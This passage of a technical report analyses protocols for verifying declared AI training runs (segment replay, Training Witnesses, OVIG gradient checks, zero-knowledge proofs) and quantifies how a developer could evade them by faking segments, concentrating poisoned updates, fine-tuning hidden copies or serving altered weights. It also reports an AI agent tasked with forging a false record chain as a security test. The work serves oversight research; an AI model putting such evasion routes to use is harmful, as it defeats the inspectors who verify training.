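A developer can avoid all these checks by finishing the declared run, sealing a truthful log and then training a copy of the final weights. The log contains no faked segment, so an inspector who replayed the entire run would find nothing wrong. Choi and colleagues begin their protocol by checking that the log ends in the weights the developer claims, but this check doesn't show that the developer uses those weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way for a developer to prove that a run contained no reinforcement learning, but the proof would also cover only the declared run.

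Chips are no obstacle to a small amount of fine-tuning. Training on the 1,000 examples would take about 18 minutes on 32 chips of the type used in the example run. This is roughly one part in 700,000 of that run's computing, far too little for compute accounting to detect. Shavit acknowledges that chip monitoring doesn't apply to the fine-tuning of existing models.

A long period of reinforcement learning is easier to notice, particularly if the inspector counts chip time. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20% of the chips' peak rate and pretraining 15 to 35%. At the midpoints, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so the 526 segments' worth in the table occupies the chips for as long as 1,052 segments of pretraining. Slack of 6% covers 600 segments, so the work seems to fit if the inspector counts operations,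 but in chip time it exceeds the slack by 452 segments. A developer who did this work during the declared run would have to fake those 452 segments, and 65 replays would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

If the developer waits until the run is over, it has to hide the work among whatever the cluster does next, such as answering users' requests. The training log stays truthful, so the 65 replays find nothing. The inspector can prevent this gain only by continuing to account for the chips after the developer has sealed the log. Measurements so far leave about 12% of a run unexplained, which would be enough to cover all 1,052 segments.

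### Tying the model in service to the log

An inspector can require that the model given to users match the last checkpoint in the log. The log must then include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining. The inspector can replay all of a short fine-tuning stage. Post-training at DeepSeek-V3's scale would take as much computing as 19 segments, or about 13 hours on 1,000 chips. The inspector would still have to check a long reinforcement learning stage by sampling.

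Even if the hash matches, the developer could show the inspector one file and run another, so the inspector also has to check answers from the running service against the sealed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe existing systems that can prove cryptographically that the two match, but the fastest needs up to 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Re-running a sample of answers on a trusted cluster takes far less computation. If an altered copy handles 1% of requests, a random sample of 299 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one from that copy. Processing 299 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in a segment. The check must be precise enough to tell altered weights from ordinary rounding, and the developer has to declare any compression it applies before release.

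With this check in place, a developer that wants its users to have an undeclared ability must put the training for it somewhere in the log. If the inspector replays the final stages in full, the developer can't add that training at the end, so the ability has to survive all the later training. This is a considerable improvement on a log that the developer can ignore after sealing it.

The check has no effect on a copy the developer keeps for itself. A company could use such a copy for its own research, and a government for cyberattacks, without its answers passing through the service the inspector samples. Shavit points out that anyone who has the weights can copy them without being detected, and that running a model requires much less specialized hardware than training it. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a few data-center chips.

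### Which gains a replay target can deny

A replay target is useful against abilities that take hundreds of segments' worth of training, if the inspector keeps the slack well below that amount and continues to account for chips after the run. A target of about 450 faked segments would cover the smaller reinforcement learning phase in the earlier example. If post-training uses as little compute as DeepSeek-V3's, a cheater doesn't need to fake anything, even with only 1% slack.

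No replay target can keep a developer from gaining an ability that 1,000 examples bring out. If the developer may use the model privately, the inspector should assume that the model has every ability that a little fine-tuning could bring out, and find out what those abilities are. Shavit lists the model's performance after fine-tuning on a particular task among the properties that monitoring could check. For the example model, a test on the scale of *s1* would take 1.5% of the computing for one replay. The inspector would need good examples, however. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, the model solved three more problems after fine-tuning on randomly chosen questions and seven more after fine-tuning on better examples, so a tester using the random questions would have missed four of the seven.

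## Tightening the checks so that a cheater must fake more

A segment counts as faked only if it fails when the inspector replays it, which depends on how large a difference the inspector tolerates between the replayed weights and the logged ones. With a loose tolerance, a developer can change many segments slightly without any of them counting as faked. A tighter tolerance prevents this, but it doesn't help against a cheat that fits into one segment. To counter that, the inspector needs to check the run in smaller pieces or find evidence that covers every step.

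### Why honest replays differ

A computer rounds the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in 32-bit precision. Adding 0.1 and −0.1 before 0.2 gives 0.200000002980, but adding 0.1 and 0.2 before −0.1 gives 0.200000017881. A GPU, the kind of chip that trains most large models, divides each calculation among thousands of threads, and each type of GPU divides it differently. With fixed random seeds and the right software settings, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but the same program produced a different model on another type.

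Fang and colleagues describe the original test that allows for such differences. Let W(t) be the logged weights at checkpoint t, W′(t) the weights that the replay produces, and d the distance between them. The inspector also trains the model several times with different random choices and measures how far apart the finished models are, which gives a reference distance d_ref. The normalized reproduction error is

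max over t of d(W(t), W′(t)) / d_ref.

The inspector accepts the replay if this error is below a threshold δ, which must be larger than the errors of honest replays and far below 1. Fang and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the best threshold because there is no precise model of how rounding errors affect training.

In a long run, the reference distance makes this test far too lenient. By the rough estimate used for splices, the example run ends about 100m from its starting point, where m is the distance an honest segment moves the weights. Two independent runs then end at least 141m apart. Rui Zhang and others assumed δ = 0.1 when they tested their forgeries, which would allow a gap of 14m in the example run. Even δ = 0.01 would allow 1.4m. A developer could then skip a whole segment, log a copy of its starting checkpoint, and pass, so the minimum faking would be zero for every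 kind of cheating.

Choi and colleagues avoid this by comparing the error with the movement in the same segment. But a tolerance of 1% lets the developer shift the weights by 0.01m in every segment. If all 10,000 shifts pointed the same way, they would add up to 100m, which is as far as the training itself moves the weights. Later training would probably reverse part of this, so 100m is an upper limit. A tolerance of 0.01% would reduce the limit to m.

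*OVIG* shows experimentally that a tolerance on weight distance gets looser as the replayed stretch gets longer. The tests made small changes to the training of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight language model, to alter selected answers. Each change had to stay within the largest distance observed between honest replays. No answers changed with one-step replays, 13% changed with 100-step replays, and all changed with 2,000-step replays. An image classifier was much easier to manipulate, and 60% of its selected answers changed even with one-step replays. The example run has 100 steps in each segment, so an inspector should not rely on weight distance alone.

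### Making replays agree exactly

If honest replays matched the log exactly, the inspector wouldn't need a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this across different GPUs by computing each layer's output in higher precision than the model needs, then rounding it. The rounding removes most small differences. Two GPUs can still round a value in opposite directions if it lies almost halfway between two rounded numbers, so the trainer records which way it rounded such values and the inspector rounds them the same way.

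This method gave identical models on three types of GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million, but rounding without the record did not. With the prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct no more than about 25 values per step, a few millionths of a percent of those in the record.

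Storage is a bigger obstacle. The compressed record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the record for the example run would take 625 petabytes, about 50 times as much as all its checkpoints combined. A model larger than GPT-2 would need more storage per token because it has more layer outputs to record. The slowdown could also be worse for a large run, which normally uses fast 16-bit arithmetic.

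An inspector who replays on the same type of chip doesn't need this record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made training exactly repeatable by fixing which routines the chips use and the order in which they add numbers. On a seven-billion-weight Llama model trained on eight H100s, the measured overhead was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192, mostly because of the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. This is far less than the factor of five for OPEN-1B, whose results are identical on all hardware.

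Those figures apply when the chips divide up the stored weights but each chip still computes whole layers. Large runs often also split the calculations within a layer across several chips, which must then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast way to add them isn't repeatable for large amounts of data, while the repeatable ways lose 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. They estimate that the better of the repeatable ways could add 6 to 10% to the time per step, although much of the delay may overlap with other work. They propose a custom routine to avoid the loss but have not built it.

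Exact matching also makes the audit sensitive to hardware faults. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example run takes 6.7 million chip-hours, so it could contain between 67 and 670 of these errors. If each spoiled a different segment, an inspector who replayed 294 segments of an honest run would find between 2 and 20 that don't match. A single mismatch would then not prove cheating, and a developer who faked ten segments could blame faulty chips. The inspector would need to know the cluster's fault rate and check the size of each mismatch.

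For the example run, an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2% is equivalent to replaying 160 to 820 segments. This is worthwhile when the developer might spread the cheating thinly, for example by replacing 1% of the data in every segment, but it does little against false data concentrated in a single segment.

### Replaying single updates during training

Checking steps instead of segments would catch many cheats that last a few hundred steps. But saving a checkpoint after every step of the example run would take 1.2 exabytes. Liu and Sharma avoid this by replaying some steps during training, while the model's state is still in memory.

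The Training Witnesses system runs a protected program alongside the training code. Before each update, the program records fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state, along with hashes of the batch. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new state. It then derives a random number from this record and uses it to decide whether to check the update, with a 1% chance of doing so. To check an update, the program restores the old state, repeats the update and compares the results. As with a sealed log, the developer has to commit to the result before the number appears. The replay uses the same chips as the original update, so differences between types of hardware don't affect the comparison.

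Each record includes a signature and a hash of the previous record. The program uses each signing key once and then replaces it, so nobody can rewrite an earlier record. It also checks that each update starts from the weights the previous update produced. The inspector can check the chain of records without repeating any training.

The fingerprint has to be quick to compute because the program takes one at every update. For a weight matrix θ, the program multiplies θ by a fixed random matrix Q with ℓ columns and hashes the product. Suppose someone changes one row of θ by δ. The fingerprint stays the same only if

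δQ = 0.

Any ℓ rows of Q are almost certainly linearly independent, so any nonzero δ that solves this equation must alter at least ℓ + 1 weights in the row. If the row has 10,000 weights and Q has 100 columns, a hidden change must alter at least 101 of the weights.

This forces a hidden edit to spread over many weights, but the developer can still put all the false data into one update if it fits. If the developer trains on an undeclared batch, the program fingerprints the resulting weights correctly and the chain stays unbroken. Only a replay reveals that the logged batch would have produced different weights.

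### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma prove a limit on the chance that a false chain passes. If at least k updates are invalid, and nobody breaks the cryptography, the chance is at most ε^k, where

ε = max(1 − p × g/w, 1 − p).

Here p is the probability of replaying an update, w is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that a hidden edit must alter. Because g is tiny compared with w, the first term is the larger one, and the bound for p = 1% is weaker than 0.99^k. With p = 1%, 100 million weights and g = 101, ε is about 1 − 10^-8, so for 250 invalid updates the theorem guarantees only a 0.00025% chance of detection.

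The guarantee is weak because a replay compares the fingerprint of the weights and only one weight chosen at random. An edit that the fingerprint misses will probably escape the single-weight check too. The proof in the appendix treats changes to the optimizer state separately. The program compares that state in full, so an update that falsifies it passes with a probability of at most 1 − p. Training on a false batch changes the gradients and therefore Adam's running averages, so the limit for false data in a run that uses Adam is 0.99^k. The weaker limit applies to direct edits of the weights that leave the optimizer state correct.

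The table uses 0.99^k for the example run and compares it with replaying 1% of the segments. It assumes that the false updates are consecutive and that replaying one always exposes it.

| False updates | Example | Segments affected | Chance of detection, 1% of segments replayed | Chance of detection, 1% of updates replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 poisoned documents in one update | 1 | 1% | 1% |
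| 4 | Four fully poisoned steps | 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 250 poisoned documents, 25 per update | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 250 | 250 poisoned documents, one per update | 3 | 3% | 92% |
| 313 | A late phase of 5 billion tokens | 4 | 4% | 96% |
| 6,250 | A late phase of 100 billion tokens | 63 | 47% | over 99.9% |

Replaying single updates instead of whole segments greatly improves the odds of catching a short phase of cheating late in the run. If 299 updates are false, replaying 1% of all updates gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, wherever the developer places them. Replaying 1% of segments gives the same chance only if the developer spreads its cheating across at least 294 segments.

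The improvement barely helps against the simplest backdoors, because a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false updates would still require replaying 26% of all updates. A developer could even fine-tune the model on 1,000 reasoning examples between two records, and the chain would contain only one invalid update.

### What the experiments tested

Liu and Sharma report detection rates for false data that agree closely with their calculations. But they spread the false data evenly, so their near-certain detection of harmful amounts of poison doesn't apply to a dishonest developer, who can control where the poison falls.

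Liu and Sharma tested weight tampering on a model with 100 million weights. The fingerprint detected random changes almost every time. It missed some changes confined to particular parts of the model, but these had almost no effect on the output. They also optimized changes specifically to evade the fingerprint, and it detected every one they report. This is reassuring because the theorem establishes so little about direct edits, but the evidence covers only the methods they tried on a small model.

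In tests on larger models, training one with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The example run has 50 times as many weights and uses thousands of chips. If the same percentage applied, its 28 days would become about 33. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%, so this may be a serious obstacle. An inspector who used the same 19% overhead to replay whole segments would have a 95% chance of catching a cheater who faked 15 of them, but 299 consecutive false updates fill only three segments.

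### Trusting a program on the developer's machine

The whole scheme depends on the program that writes the records, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy the program's secrets, imitate it or change it without breaking the chain. Their practical version uses obfuscation to protect the program. Because the program shares a software environment with the training code, they added checks for interference, which they describe as best-effort.

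To test the protection, they gave the program to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false chain. It failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit, and they don't claim the protection is exhaustive. A company or government that wants to hide a forbidden run could assign a team to the problem for months. If the team succeeded, it could invent every record, and no number of replays inside the program would help. An inspector with reason to distrust the developer would want the program to run on hardware both sides have vetted.

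Ordinary replay lets a cheater smuggle weights or data inside the declared training program. In Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma narrow this loophole by measuring the size of the compiled update program, which limits how much it can contain. A short program that pulls the weights in a chosen direction might still fit within that limit, so someone has to read the program. Their proof doesn't cover information hidden in the starting weights, so the inspector still needs the seed rule to prevent that.

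Liu and Sharma register each attempt in advance and treat an aborted run as a failure, so that a developer can't start over whenever the program selects a false update to check. But hardware faults also interrupt honest runs on clusters with thousands of chips, and any exception for these faults gives a cheater an excuse to restart.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* keeps the replay outside the developer's control and tries to tighten the tolerance. After replaying a stretch of training, its committee computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the logged ones. Small deliberate changes are easier to see in the gradients because clipping and scaling can shrink them before they reach the weights. The committee compares the whole distribution of differences between the two gradients with the largest differences found in honest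 replays on ten types of GPU, multiplied by three as a safety margin.

In the replayed stretches, this method caught every attack tested, including leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing old gradients, computing in lower precision than declared and altering the input data. On average, the attacks produced differences between about 700 and two million times the allowed size. The method also blocked the targeted changes that the weight-distance test accepted, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints.

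The gradient comparison therefore raises the minimum number of segments a developer must fake when the cheat relies on small changes spread over many segments. It doesn't require identical chips or exact arithmetic. A developer who packs the cheat into one segment still has to fake only that segment, and the inspector still has to draw it to catch the cheat.

Longer stretches can make packing more attractive. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage by a factor of about 2,000, and replaying 5% of the training then adds 14.3% to the total computing. But a cheat that lasts 2,000 steps can then fit into a single stretch, which the committee has a 5% chance of replaying. If checkpoints came every 100 steps, the committee would have a 64% chance of catching the same cheat.

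False alarms also matter when the committee replays many stretches. Limits derived from one data set wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches when applied to training on another. At the 1.1% rate, if the errors were independent, an honest developer would have a 96% chance of at least one rejection in 294 replays. Other changes of settings led to wrong rejections of at most 0.1% of stretches, which would still give up to a 25% chance. The inspector would have to set new limits for each run and investigate a failure before treating it as evidence of cheating.

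The attack tests covered fine-tuning of selected layers in models with at most a few billion weights. The method gives the committee access to the weights and data and assumes that most of its members are honest. It does not cover attacks on the optimizer state, so an inspector who uses it should compare that state separately.

### Proving a step without revealing it

The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the weights and data private. The developer hashes intermediate results from every layer at every step. The inspector later chooses a step and asks about randomly selected numbers in its calculations. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that those numbers follow from the hashed inputs. If the inspector checks 4,605 numbers from each matrix, it is almost certain to notice a deviation that affects at least 1% of a matrix's entries.

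Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete step of a 405-billion-weight model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. That is 14 times the $1,000 cost of training one step in their example of a $100 million run with 100,000 steps. They suggest combining 10 complete proofs with about 10,600 smaller ones, for $326,000 in all. About 26% of the steps must be false for 10 complete proofs to have a 95% chance of including a false one. A smaller proof covers only part of a step and relies on the hashes of its inputs, so it may miss a false calculation elsewhere in the same step.

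The proofs make a check more private, which may persuade a developer to agree to one, but they don't raise the minimum a cheater must fake, because the check is no more likely to select a single false step. They also haven't been shown to work at this scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a proof of the backward pass, the part of a step that computes the gradients, the riskiest item on their list. When they wrote, nobody had demonstrated one for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use.

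*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by proving the finished model's loss instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. For the parts of the calculation measured so far, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on how long training lasted, because the proof doesn't cover the training. This method can test a confidential model's abilities, but it doesn't change how much of the log a cheater must fake, because two models with entirely different histories can have the same loss.

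Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose devices that could raise the minimum a cheater must fabricate, without any sampling. The devices would hash the traffic between the cluster's servers so that the inspector can match it to the declared steps. Each training step requires the servers to exchange data, so undeclared steps would show up as extra exchanges. To hide them, a developer would have to run them in place of declared steps. Without this monitoring, the 315 small updates in the earlier fine-tuning example could all fit between two logged ones. With it, the developer might have to falsify as many as 315 declared steps, and replaying 1% of single updates would then have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

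The developer could reduce that number by using fewer, larger updates. It could also avoid the devices by training inside one server, where they can't record any traffic. The devices don't yet exist in the required form. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list an open-hardware device fast enough for these links and a reliable way to match the traffic to the calculations in the log as open problems.
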